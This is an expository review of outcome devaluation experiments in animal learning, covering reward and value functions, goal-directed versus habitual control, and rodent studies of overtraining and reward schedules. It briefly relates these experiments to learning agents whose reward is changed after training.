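# Outcome devaluation experiments and how reward changes propagate into behavior

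## Rewards, learned values and the devaluation test

Outcome devaluation is a procedure from the study of animal learning. An experimenter teaches an animal an action that earns a reward, makes the reward undesirable, and then observes whether the animal keeps performing the action. Psychologists have used the procedure since the early 1980s, at first with rats that pressed levers for food and later with mice and people, to find out whether an action depends on how much the animal currently wants its result. The procedure is also relevant to other agents that learn from reward, including artificial ones. If someone changes what an agent finds rewarding after it has learned its task, its behavior may change at once or lag for a long time, depending on what the agent stored while it learned.

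### Reward, value and policy

A man stops for coffee at the same shop every morning on his way to work. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a 2022 review of research on eating, treats this as a likely habit. The man enjoys the coffee because of his reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to what happens now. An animal's reward function is roughly its innate drives, while an AI agent's is a piece of code or a trained model. The street corner before the shop is not pleasant in itself, but he has learned that something good follows it. His value function is this learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or action will bring. He also has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and at the corner his policy is to turn left.

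Now he starts a medicine that makes coffee taste of metal, and nobody warns him. His reward function gives a different result for the same sip. The next morning he turns left as readily as before, because he learned to value that corner from hundreds of earlier cups and won't discover the change until he drinks.

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a survey of this area of learning theory, give the standard definition of value. For a situation s and a given policy, it comes to

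V(s) = E[R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations that follow s, R is the reward function, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because R appears on the right-hand side, changing the reward function immediately changes the correct value of every situation that leads to the altered reward. But the agent has only an estimate of that value, built from past rewards, and the estimate does not automatically change when R does.

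An agent can correct the estimate by repeating the experience. In temporal-difference learning, it adjusts the stored value according to the difference between what it predicted and the reward it received plus the value of the next situation. Alternatively, an agent that knows which situation leads to which can recalculate the value. Carvalho and colleagues point out that an agent with an internal model can usually account for a local change by altering the model in one place, whereas cached values, which the agent looks up when choosing without considering the outcome, must be corrected for every situation that leads to the change. For the coffee drinker, those are the cup, the shop door, the corner and perhaps his own front door.

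### Two accounts of a trained action

In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists explained trained actions by links between situations and responses. A reward that follows an action strengthens the link, so the situation later triggers the action. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the favored comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. On this account, food strengthens the link during training but plays no part in the later choice, so a rat could press a lever for weeks without knowing that this produces pellets.

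Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, thought this explained too little and proposed that animals form something like a map. Rats that had wandered through a maze without reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze, so they must have picked up its layout when nothing was strengthening any response. On this kind of account, the rat presses the lever because it knows that pressing brings a pellet and it wants one.

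Psychologists now keep both accounts and apply them to different actions. A goal-directed action requires the animal to believe that the action causes the outcome and to want the outcome now. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter on this dual-system theory, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. A habit is an action that the situation triggers and that persists when its outcome loses its value. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, describe a driver who plans to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to work but, once in the familiar car, goes straight to the office.

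Watson and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same mice pressed a lever for the same pellets as a goal-directed action in one setting and out of habit in another. They also review evidence that the two kinds of control depend on different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. In rodents, disabling the inner part of the upper striatum makes trained actions habitual, and disabling the outer part makes habitual actions goal-directed again.

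Dolan and Dayan compare these two kinds of action with two very similar methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with agents that learn from reward. Model-based control predicts each action's consequences by searching a tree of possible futures, and evaluates each outcome at its current worth. Its choices are therefore right as soon as that worth changes, but the search soon becomes unmanageable as the tree deepens. Model-free control chooses by cached values or action strengths learned from past reward, without predicting consequences. It is quick, but it can acquire new values only through direct experience.

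Not everyone accepts the theory that habits are model-free control. One way to test it is to give the same people a devaluation task and a choice task that distinguishes model-free from model-based control. In the choice task, one option usually leads to place A and occasionally to place B, while the other usually leads to B. If a rare trip to B is rewarded, a model-free chooser repeats the same option, whereas a model-based chooser is more likely to switch to the option that usually leads to B. *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, a 2014 study, gave volunteers both tasks. As a group, they turned away from the devalued option and also showed the model-based pattern, as the theory predicts, although the analyses included only 14 and 17 people.

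The main objection concerns how habits form. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, a 2024 report of experiments that varied how often participants repeated their responses, argues that because model-free learning depends on reward, it fails to capture an action that is independent of its outcome. Watson and colleagues describe a rival model by Miller and colleagues, in which habits grow from repetition alone, whether or not the action was rewarded, but note that it lacked direct experimental support. More recently, *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) reported modelling evidence that its participants' habits strengthened only through repetition.

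The disagreement makes little difference to the devaluation test itself, because either a stored value or a bare link would leave a rat pressing for a pellet that it would refuse. The two should differ later, once pressing delivers the devalued pellet. A stored value should then fall, whereas a link built by repetition should fade only as the rat starts doing something else.

### The four stages of the experiment

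During training, a habit and a goal-directed action look the same, because in both cases the rat presses a lever and gets a pellet. The devaluation test is designed to distinguish them. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the classic design, in which rats learn to press a lever for pellets, learn to associate the pellets with illness, and then get the lever back without any pellets. A final stage confirms that the rats reject the pellets.

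Experimenters have to plan the training carefully. An animal that has not yet learned what its action brings will fail to adjust when the outcome loses its value, and the experimenter may mistake its ignorance for habit. Long practice can also turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Experimenters reward only some of the presses, because a rat rewarded for every press would give up so soon after the pellets stopped that the test would yield too few presses to compare.

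Devaluation takes place after training and apart from the action. In the illness version, the animal eats the pellets and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick. If the rat became ill while pressing the lever, the lever itself might become unpleasant, and a simple link between situation and response could explain why the rat stopped. The experiment also needs a control group. Bouton's control rats get the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so any general effect of illness appears in both groups, which differ only in whether they dislike the pellet.

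The extinction test comes next. The action no longer produces any outcome, so the animal cannot learn the outcome's new value through the action. If pressing still produced pellets, the rat would taste something disgusting and press less, and a purely model-free learner would do the same after a few mouthfuls. Without pellets, a rat that presses less than the controls must be combining two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is bad. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, a 2013 rat study, used both versions back to back, with five minutes in which the lever produced nothing, followed by 25 minutes in which it produced pellets and the rats could learn their new value by pressing.

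When the reward is withheld, pressing declines in every group and the gap between groups shrinks. Watson and colleagues warn that the result can therefore depend on how long a period researchers analyze, with a short period more likely to reveal goal-directed behavior than a long one.

The last stage is to offer the food. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, a mouse study from 2026, the animals ate either pellets or ordinary chow freely for an hour, spent 15 minutes with levers that delivered no food, and then had 15 minutes to eat from two grams of each food. If mice that had filled up on pellets still ate them eagerly, their continued pressing would not be evidence of habit, because the pellets would not have lost their value. When the food is devalued by illness, the animal might also have forgotten its aversion by the time of the test. *Functional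 heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex dissociates outcome devaluation*, a 2018 study of rats that learned cues for food, checked for this with an extra session after the main test. The rats were given each food again and then heard or saw its cue, so that the researchers could tell a lost aversion from a failure to use it.

Even a complete experiment gives stronger evidence when pressing drops than when it persists. A drop shows that the rat knew what pressing brings, whereas persistence means only that the experimenter failed to find a difference. Watson and colleagues list other possible causes of persistence, including confusion, apathy and too few animals. Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. In one human study that Watson and colleagues discuss, only about a third of the participants worked less for the devalued food, yet the group as a whole was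 classified as goal-directed.

Noting that researchers had no agreed positive sign of habit, Turner and Balleine (2023) tried to supply one in *Stimulus control of habits*. Their rats learned two responses, each to its own cue, that earned the same food. After the food was devalued, the rats kept making each response to its own cue, as they would if the situation were linked to the response. This is better evidence of habit than persistence alone, which is the basis of most published claims.

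### How an outcome loses its worth

Experimenters can make an outcome less desirable by giving the subject new experience with it, telling the subject about it, or altering a bodily need. These methods act on different parts of the learner, though they look interchangeable in a summary of results.

When food is paired with illness, the rat learns something new about that particular pellet, but its innate drives do not change. It dislikes nausea as much after the experiment as it did before. Computer modellers often blur this distinction for convenience. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a 2011 modelling paper, represents food paired with poison as a reward that has gone from +1 to −1, which models what the rat learned as a change to the reward function.

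People can also learn an outcome's new worth from instructions. In one of the five experiments reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), participants learned responses that avoided electric shocks to either wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks. Participants stopped expecting shocks there, although a shock would have hurt as much as before. Instruction can raise an outcome's importance just as quickly. *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* (2026) found that people's startle responses to a warning signal increased as soon as they were told that a strong unpleasant stimulus would return, before they had felt it again. Purely model-free learning would have required them to experience the stimulus again first.

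A change in bodily need changes the reward itself. Dolan and Dayan, in defining reward, note that water is worth more to a thirsty animal, and *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, a 2020 paper on how brain circuits combine habit and control, lists not being hungry among changes to the reward function. Changes in hunger, thirst and salt shortage are therefore the closest that animal experiments come to a reward edit, a deliberate change to an agent's reward function after some training. How close they come depends on the procedure. Feeding an animal its fill of pellets reduces its need, but it also lets the animal taste pellets while full, so the animal gains new experience as its need changes. Watson and colleagues add that fullness may itself act as a change of setting and bring back goal-directed control.

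Hunger or thirst could also be treated as part of the animal's situation, with one fixed reward function covering every state of its body. In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan considers this for rats short of salt and finds that it does not fit the standard learning theory. Under that theory, the shortage could influence behavior only after the rat had learned what follows when it is short of salt. Yet rats that lacked salt for the first time preferred a flavor they had earlier tasted with it, before they had any chance to learn this. Dayan's model instead gives the animal a hard-wired evaluator whose output shifts with need, alongside values learned in the ordinary way.

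## Rats stop pressing for a pellet that made them ill

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, were the first to report that rats press less for a food that has since made them ill. They taught hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a different food for free. They then used illness to turn some rats against the food they had worked for and the rest against the free food. When the lever was available again but no longer produced food, the rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

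The training was short, at roughly 500 presses for 100 rewards. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this early work, reports that every press earned a reward until a rat had 50. After that, about one press in nine earned a reward, at unpredictable points, until the rat had 50 more. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, identify the food as sucrose pellets. Over several rounds of devaluation, the rats ate the pellets and became ill from lithium chloride, and they came to eat fewer pellets than the controls.

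In the classic design, the control rats develop no food aversion, but Adams and Dickinson's controls learned to reject a food. Both of their groups therefore fell ill after eating and developed an aversion, and they differed only in whether pressing had produced the food they rejected. Researchers still use this arrangement. The 2018 study *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex dissociates outcome devaluation* gave its rats a free alternative food in a separate session each day and devalued that food in the controls, with eight rats in each group.

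Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice, and the second version addressed another possible explanation for the first result. In the first experiment, the rats received the two foods on different days. They might therefore have associated the lever days as a whole with one food and lost interest in those days when that food became disgusting. In the second experiment, the two foods alternated strictly within each session, so both were equally associated with the same chamber and session. Again, the rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less.

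Adams and Dickinson ended each experiment with a reacquisition test, in which pressing produced food again, to check whether the control rats had pressed more because they had acquired a weaker aversion. These tests confirmed that the controls disliked the free food about as much as the other rats disliked the food they had earned.

### What the situation-response account can't explain

If food had only strengthened a link between the situation and the response, both groups should have pressed equally often in the extinction test. All the rats had finished training with the same kind of lever on the same schedule before any were made ill, so their links should have been equally strong.

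Any general effect of illness would have slowed the controls too, so the only remaining difference is which food was paired with illness. The rats must therefore have stored something about which food went with the lever. Adams and Dickinson discussed their results in terms of whether the animal's learning includes the reward itself.

The result depends on the conditions of training, and Adams had already found the opposite in a 1980 experiment that Nelson describes. He trained rats for five days to press for sucrose pellets. In the first session every press produced a pellet, and in the next four, each half an hour long, a press produced one only after a delay that varied around one minute. He then paired the pellets with illness, and in the extinction test these rats pressed as often as the controls. They pressed less once pressing produced pellets again, so they had acquired the aversion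 but had not acted on it in the extinction test. Nelson suggests that the amount or type of training had already made the action habitual. The situation-response account is therefore wrong as a complete theory of trained actions, though it may be right about some of them.

In the 1981 experiment, rats with the devalued food pressed less but did not stop. The two experimenters suspected that the remaining presses were habitual. If so, the drop shows how much of the pressing depended on the pellet's current value, and the rest came from a stored tendency alone.

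An incomplete aversion would also leave some pressing, but *Contextual control of operant behavior* describes rats that still responded somewhat after a complete aversion to one outcome. The rats had learned that an action's outcome depended on the chamber they were in, and they cut back in a way that required this knowledge. The researchers concluded that the rats might also have formed a direct link between the chamber and the response.

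Even a rat with no habit might press a little. It is hungry, has little else to do in the chamber, and can't be sure the lever still produces the pellet it has learned to hate, so it has a reason to try the lever. If this explanation is right, the remaining presses should fade as the rat finds that no food comes. But pressing fades in extinction whatever drives it, so the decline alone can't show which explanation is correct.

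### Two actions, two outcomes

Rats differ in how hungry they are, how vigorously they press and how sick the drug makes them. Control groups do not fully remove the effect of these differences, which in small groups can hide a real effect or produce a false one. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla instead compared two actions within each rat. Each rat learned to earn one outcome with one action and a different outcome with another. The experimenters then devalued one of the outcomes and tested whether the rat would cut back more on the action that had produced it than on the other.

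Anything that affects the whole animal, such as general sickness, fear of the chamber or low spirits, should reduce both actions. Each rat serves as its own control, even if it is slow or very hungry. The design also tests whether the rat knows which action produces which outcome. A rat that had learned only that responding brings food would have no reason to favor one action over the other.

Nelson describes an experiment in which Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for the same reward and a nose poke for a different one. They then paired one of the rewards with illness and tested the two responses in extinction. Both fell by the same amount, although the rats had practiced one far more than the other. Rescorla used a similar arrangement in the 1990s. As Balleine and colleagues describe it, hungry rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one for food pellets and the other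 for a sucrose solution. After a single pairing of one outcome with illness, the rats performed the action that had earned that outcome less often when both actions were available.

Letting the rat choose also makes the test more sensitive. In *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, 14 rats drank their fill of either sucrose or a starchy maltodextrin solution, then had nine minutes with a single lever that produced nothing. They pressed less if that lever had earned the liquid they had just drunk, but only during the first three minutes. The researchers had seen a larger effect when both levers were available. They attributed the difference to competition between the two responses and to the rat's greater sensitivity to value when it can compare the options. Finding no drop in pressing with one lever is therefore weaker evidence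 of habit than finding none with two.

The two-outcome design doesn't answer one objection. Rats approach and handle a lever that signals food even if pressing it does nothing, so the lever might serve as a signal for pellets and the chain as a signal for sucrose. If pellets become disgusting, the rat might then lose interest in the lever without ever having learned that pressing it produces pellets. The older account would still fail, because the rat must have stored information about a particular food, but the drop in pressing would be weaker evidence that the rat anticipates the consequences of its actions.

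Balleine and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens, at least for actions performed close to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for water. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. In a single 30-minute session, the sequence produced sucrose solution instead of water. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, a delay that had not reduced the appeal of sucrose in earlier experiments. During the sucrose session, the two groups had performed each action at similar rates, between five and seven times a minute.

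In the extinction test the next day, the rats injected immediately made fewer of the responses that came just before the sucrose, but as many of the earlier responses as the other group. When sucrose returned in a later session, both actions declined in the rats injected immediately. Balleine and colleagues attribute the early drop in the final action to a process driven by signals of food. They argue that the earlier action depends on the value of the outcome as the rat has experienced it, which is why it fell in extinction only after the rat had tasted the sucrose again since the illness. If they are right, a rat that stops performing an action beside the food tray may be reacting to a signal, and a drop in an action further from the food is better evidence of planning.

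### Illness and satiety

The other common way to devalue a food is to let the rat eat its fill of it just before the test. This makes the rat tire of that food, but it also makes the rat less hungry in general. Experimenters separate the two effects by comparing rats that filled up on the food they had worked for with rats that filled up on a different food. If the two meals are equally filling, general hunger should be about the same in both groups, and only the desire for the earned food should differ.

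Satiety wears off, so an experimenter can test the same rat after each kind of meal and again weeks later. An aversion caused by illness lasts much longer, so with only one outcome the experimenter usually has to compare different animals, and differences between them affect the results more.

How long satiety reduces a rat's work for a food depends partly on where the rat ate it. In *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, rats learned two actions for two foods and then ate one of the foods freely for an hour in separate feeding cages. When the researchers tested them immediately or two hours later, the rats ate less of that food and worked less for it. After five hours they still ate less of it but worked for it as much as for the other food, so they had evidently stopped using its lower value when they chose what to do. An experimenter who tested only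 at five hours could have called the action a habit. When the rats had eaten in the chamber where they worked, however, they worked less for the food even after five hours.

The test setting can matter even when the devaluation has worked. *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* used two levers and devalued one outcome by satiety, then tested the same rats in several settings. The rats pressed less on the lever for the devalued outcome in the training setting and in one they associated with ordinary chow. In a setting they associated with junk food, they pressed both levers equally. Their total pressing was about the same in every setting, so the junk-food setting had not made them more active.

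An aversion based on illness also has to carry over from the place where the rat learned it to the place where it is tested. In a 1982 experiment that Nelson describes, Adams tried to avoid this problem by feeding the rats in the lever chambers before he injected the drug. Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017), in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, instead induced the illness in the home cage. They then put the food in the tray of the lever chamber, and the rats that had fallen ill after eating it refused much of it there too. Taste aversions can therefore transfer between places, at least when measured by how much the rat eats.

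The same experiment shows that the method of devaluation can change whether a rat's behavior looks goal-directed or habitual. On each trial, a lever came out, the rat had to press it five times, and the lever withdrew as the reward arrived. Eleven rats worked for grain pellets and 12 for a sucrose solution. After five sessions on this schedule, Vandaele and colleagues fed them to satiety. The pellet-trained rats pressed less after a meal of pellets than after a meal of sucrose, the usual sign of a goal-directed action, while the sucrose-trained rats pressed about equally after either meal. The researchers later devalued the rewards by pairing them with illness in half the rats. Neither the pellet-trained nor the sucrose-trained rats reduced their pressing, so by this test the pellet-trained rats were acting from habit.

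Vandaele and colleagues suspect that the satiety test can mislead, because rats in their experiments took in more calories when they filled up on pellets than on sucrose. For a pellet-trained rat, the meal of pellets is the devaluing one, so it both makes pellets less appealing and reduces hunger more. Pressing would fall even if the rat did not know what the lever produced. For a sucrose-trained rat, pellets are the comparison meal, so their extra calories reduce pressing in the condition that should keep it high. The calorie difference could therefore make pellet-trained rats look goal-directed and sucrose-trained rats look habitual.

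The researchers tested whether uneven calories explained the sucrose-trained rats' persistence by replacing the pellets with a maltodextrin solution that had the same calories as the sucrose. A new group of 11 rats still pressed equally after either meal, so uneven calories don't explain it. The researchers did not run a matching check for pellets, where it would have helped most. But they repeated the illness result in another group of pellet-trained rats after only five sessions, so the extra training between the two tests is unlikely to have caused it.

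The difference may also come from the statistics. Vandaele and colleagues compared each rat with itself in the satiety test, but in the illness test they had to compare five or six pellet-trained rats with a similar number of others. With so few animals, they could have missed a modest drop. But the groups showed no sign of a difference, and the second group gave the same result.

A rat that keeps pressing after the illness may not be acting out of habit either. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, argue that a learner that uses an internal model can keep choosing a devalued option. They connect this with latent causal inference, in which a learner groups its experiences by the unseen circumstances that seem to have produced them. Such a rat might treat the pellets that made it sick in the home cage as different from the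 pellets the lever delivers. It could then know what the lever does and dislike the bad pellets, but keep pressing because it does not apply that dislike to the lever's pellets.

That explanation fits the rats in Vandaele's study less well than it first appears to. After the illness, they had encountered the food in the lever chamber and refused it, so they had evidence that the pellets there were bad too. They had also tasted the food again since falling ill, and *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* reports that in some experiments illness reduces responding only after this happens. A rat might still distinguish between pellets that arrive without pressing and pellets that follow five presses, but that would be a very fine distinction.

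## Overtrained rats keep pressing for the devalued pellet

Adams and Dickinson's rats had earned only 100 pellets when the pellets made them ill, and their pressing still reflected the pellets' lower value. In a study published in 1982, Adams tested the effect of longer practice. Some rats earned 100 sucrose pellets by pressing a lever, and others earned 500. He then paired the pellets with lithium chloride for part of each group, before giving all the rats the lever without any pellets. Rats with the aversion pressed less than the controls if they had earned 100 pellets, but about as often if they had earned 500.

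*Investigating habits*, a review of research methods, reports that animals generally cut back on an action whose reward has lost its value if their training ended soon after they mastered the action, but not if it went on well beyond that point. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with the discovery and cites a long series of replications. Computer modellers usually explain the effect as a shift from planning to cached values.

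A rat that earns 500 pellets presses more than a rat that earns 100, but it also eats five times as many pellets while hungry. Dickinson and colleagues tried to separate these two factors in their 1995 study, *Motivational Control after Extended Instrumental Training*. They tested rats that were no longer hungry, some of which had already eaten the pellets when not hungry. This experience made the rats press less after short training but made no difference after long training. A second experiment linked the loss of this effect to the number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, rather than to how much they had pressed. In a final experiment, even overtrained rats pressed less once they had eaten the pellets more often without being hungry.

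Some overtrained rats may therefore be acting on an out-of-date idea of how good the pellet is, rather than pressing without regard to it. This explanation is less convincing for Adams's rats, because illness usually makes a food repellent, whereas a full stomach only makes it less attractive. But his design didn't separate practice at pressing from experience of the pellets.

### When extra pressing brings no extra food

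In 1985 Dickinson proposed that habits form because practice makes it harder for an animal to detect that its action causes the reward. He argued that an animal learns this connection by experiencing the rates of action and reward rising and falling together. A rat that is new to the lever presses in bursts, and its food arrives in bursts too. After weeks of practice, it presses at a steady pace and the food arrives at a steady rate, so it rarely experiences one changing with the other. Its knowledge that pressing brings food then weakens, while the link between the lever and the response stays strong.

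The proposal also predicts that some reward schedules should produce habits sooner than others. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food, so more presses always bring more food. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, compare the interval schedule to nectar, which runs out when an animal takes it and returns with time. They describe each schedule by a formula that gives the reward rate, Y, for a press rate, B. For a ratio schedule it is

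Y = nB

where n is the chance that a press produces food. For an interval schedule, a widely accepted form is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average interval and a is a constant that depends on the experiment.

If one press in 20 produces a pellet, a rat that presses 20 times a minute earns one pellet a minute, and a rat that presses 40 times earns two. If a pellet instead becomes available every 30 seconds on average (t = 0.5 minutes, with a = 1), the rat earns about 1.8 pellets a minute at 20 presses a minute and about 1.9 at 40. Doubling its pressing brings only about 5 percent more food, because the interval makes up most of the wait between pellets, and pressing faster shortens only the few seconds after it.

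This difference could explain why the earliest devaluation experiments failed. Perez and Dickinson point out that those studies, including Adams's in 1980, used interval schedules, while Adams and Dickinson found their effect in 1981 with a ratio schedule. But the two schedules can also differ in how often a press produces food and in how much food the rat receives. Dickinson and two colleagues controlled for both in 1983 by yoking the groups, using one rat's results to set another's conditions. In one comparison, they gave each ratio-trained rat the same chance of food per press that an interval-trained rat had experienced. In another, they gave interval-trained rats food at the rate that ratio-trained rats had earned it. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained rats. Many later rodent studies confirmed the difference.

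Interval schedules also reward waiting, because a pellet is more likely to be ready the longer a rat waits between presses. Perez and Dickinson doubt that this matters much, citing a 2010 experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson. Some hungry rats chose between two levers, one for grain pellets and one for a sugar solution, both on interval schedules. Other rats had a single lever for one of the foods and received the other without having to press. Although the interval schedules rewarded waiting in both groups, only the rats trained with two levers pressed less for a devalued food. They did so even when the test offered only one lever.

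Dickinson's account can explain this. A rat that moves between two levers stops pressing one while it works on the other, so its rates of pressing and reward on each lever keep rising and falling. The same reasoning suggests that experiments that train each rat on two actions for two outcomes, as Colwill and Rescorla's did, will rarely produce a habit.

Perez and Dickinson turned the idea into a model. The simulated rat remembers the last 400 seconds as 20 slices of 20 seconds each. It counts the presses, b, and the rewards, r, in every slice and computes an ordinary correlation between them:

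ρ = cov(b, r) / (s_b s_r)

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two counts vary together, and s_b and s_r are their standard deviations. The strength of goal-directed control, g, is then a weighted average of the latest correlation and the average of earlier ones, ρ̄:

g = θρ + (1 − θ)ρ̄

Perez and Dickinson usually set the weight θ to 0.5. When they gave simulated rats the same chance of reward per press on both schedules, the interval schedule produced a lower correlation. The correlation on an interval schedule is too weak to explain why real rats press so persistently. The model therefore includes a second process, habit, which depends on how often food closely follows a press, and adds the two together.

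The model also predicts that delaying the food weakens goal-directed control. If food arrives 20 seconds after the press that earned it, it always falls into a later slice than the press, which lowers the correlation. In 2019 Urcelay and Jonkman reported that a 20-second delay abolished the effect of devaluation, compared with immediate food. But the delay might also have kept the rats from learning that pressing produced food, and they may have ignored devaluation for that reason rather than out of habit.

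The type of reward matters too. *Ethanol exposure interacts with training conditions to influence behavioral adaptation* (Mangieri, Cofresí and Gonzales, 2014) summarizes the group's earlier work with rats that had only limited training. Devaluation did not reduce pressing in rats that worked for sweetened alcohol on an interval schedule. It did reduce pressing in rats on a ratio schedule and in rats that worked for the sweet solution without alcohol. The interval schedule therefore produced the apparent habit only in combination with alcohol.

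### Long training without habit

The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. Some of these studies used two actions with two outcomes, for which Dickinson's account predicts goal-directed control, and others used ratio schedules. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule that rewarded one press in three on average. The researchers tested them after 50 sessions and again after at least 100. Both times, the rats pressed the alcohol lever less if they had just drunk alcohol than if they had just drunk sugar solution, and the difference had not clearly shrunk by the later test. Some rats became less sensitive to devaluation with further training, while others became more sensitive.

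Bouton's laboratory found another exception, this time on an interval schedule. In most of these experiments, a rat can press the lever freely for half an hour or more. Everyday habits usually start with a specific cue, so Bouton's group played a tone for 30 seconds at a time and rewarded presses only during the tone, on a schedule that averaged one pellet every 30 seconds. They trained rats for 4, 22 or 66 sessions, then made the pellets unpleasant for some rats in each group. Even after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pellets, rats with the aversion pressed less than those without it. In rats that press without a tone, about 360 pellets can be enough to produce a habit.

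This result seems to fit Dickinson's account, but a follow-up by Bouton's group doesn't. The rats had pressed and earned food during the tone and done little of either in silence, so the two rates kept changing together. Bouton's group noticed that about half the tones ended without a pellet. When they arranged for every tone to bring at least one pellet, with the same total number of rewarded presses, the rats formed a habit, while rats that earned pellets in only half the tones remained goal-directed. On Dickinson's account, reliable rewards should have made the connection between pressing and food at least as easy to detect, so the rats that got them should have remained goal-directed too.

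Bouton suggests that the rats stop paying attention to what they are doing. According to an established theory of learning, animals attend less to a cue once it predicts food perfectly, and the same may be true of their own behavior. An uncertain reward would keep them attending to it. His group found the same pattern with a tone of only six seconds, but when the cue was a lever that came out of the wall, habits formed whether or not the rewards were reliable.

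Vandaele and colleagues, who introduced that lever procedure, saw signs of habit within six sessions. They trained 13 rats for sucrose or grain pellets. After one session, the rats worked less for a food they had just eaten their fill of, but after six sessions this effect was gone. In their larger experiment, though, rats trained with pellets still showed the effect after five sessions.

Rats can also appear habitual after very little training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats that pressed on an interval schedule and then ate their fill of either the training food or ordinary chow. Rats with 16 training sessions pressed less for the devalued food, but rats with two or eight sessions did not, and neither did rats with more than 16. The early insensitivity probably has a different cause from the later one, since a rat that has barely learned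 to press has had little time to form a habit.

### The 2026 experiment with head-fixed mice

It is hard to watch the same brain cells while an action becomes a habit if the animal is moving around. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) therefore trained mice whose heads were held still by a metal ring. The mice had limited access to water and pressed a lever for chocolate or vanilla Ensure, a nutritional drink.

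At first every press earned a drink, until the mouse had pressed 50 times in an hour on two consecutive days. All the mice then spent one day on a 15-second interval schedule before moving to a 30-second one, where the limited-training group spent two days and the overtrained group spent seven. Because both groups had the same schedule, Manusky and colleagues could test the effect of practice alone.

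Each mouse then took two ten-minute tests in which the lever produced nothing. Before one test it had 45 minutes of free access to the flavor it had worked for, and before the other it had 45 minutes with the other flavor. Mice with limited training pressed much less after drinking the flavor they had worked for, while overtrained mice pressed about equally after either flavor. The interaction between training and test day was significant (p < 0.0001, 27 mice).

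Manusky and colleagues then reversed the consequences of pressing. For an hour, drinks arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock, so a mouse got the most drinks by leaving the lever alone. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and received fewer drinks. They also pressed more in a test without drinks the next day. This comparison is between groups, so mice that pressed more overall could also look inflexible. The devaluation test avoids this problem by comparing each mouse with itself.

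The result is hard to fit to Dickinson's formula. Manusky and colleagues' rules for allotting water cover sessions of up to 100 presses, fewer than two a minute. If the mice pressed no faster than that, a mouse that doubled its pressing from that pace on a 30-second interval schedule would still have earned about a third more rewards. Practice may still have weakened the connection the mice experienced between pressing and reward, by making their pressing more regular. The overtrained mice had also spent five more days drinking their flavor while thirsty, so the experiment doesn't settle whether practice or experience of the reward makes the difference, a question the 1995 rat study raised.

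### How reliable the effect is

Overtraining can make rodents insensitive to devaluation. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* lists earlier experiments that found this with sucrose pellets, ordinary food pellets and alcohol. But the effect depends heavily on the procedure, and it appears most often when an animal has one action, one reward and an interval schedule that keeps it working for long periods. When the animal can choose between two levers, or when a cue predicts food only half the time, behavior often remains goal-directed even after long practice. The number of rewards alone is therefore a poor predictor of insensitivity. In Bouton's experiments, about 360 rewards were enough to produce it in one procedure, but about 1,054 were too few in another.

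Introductions to new papers tend to describe the effect more simply. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) says that responses gradually change from goal-directed to habitual with extended training in a consistent setting, which is a fair summary of many experiments but leaves out the failures. Some apparent habits may also result from weak devaluation. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) make this warning the subtitle of *The evaluation of devaluation*, their paper on human experiments. Overtraining has been even less dependable in people, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts.

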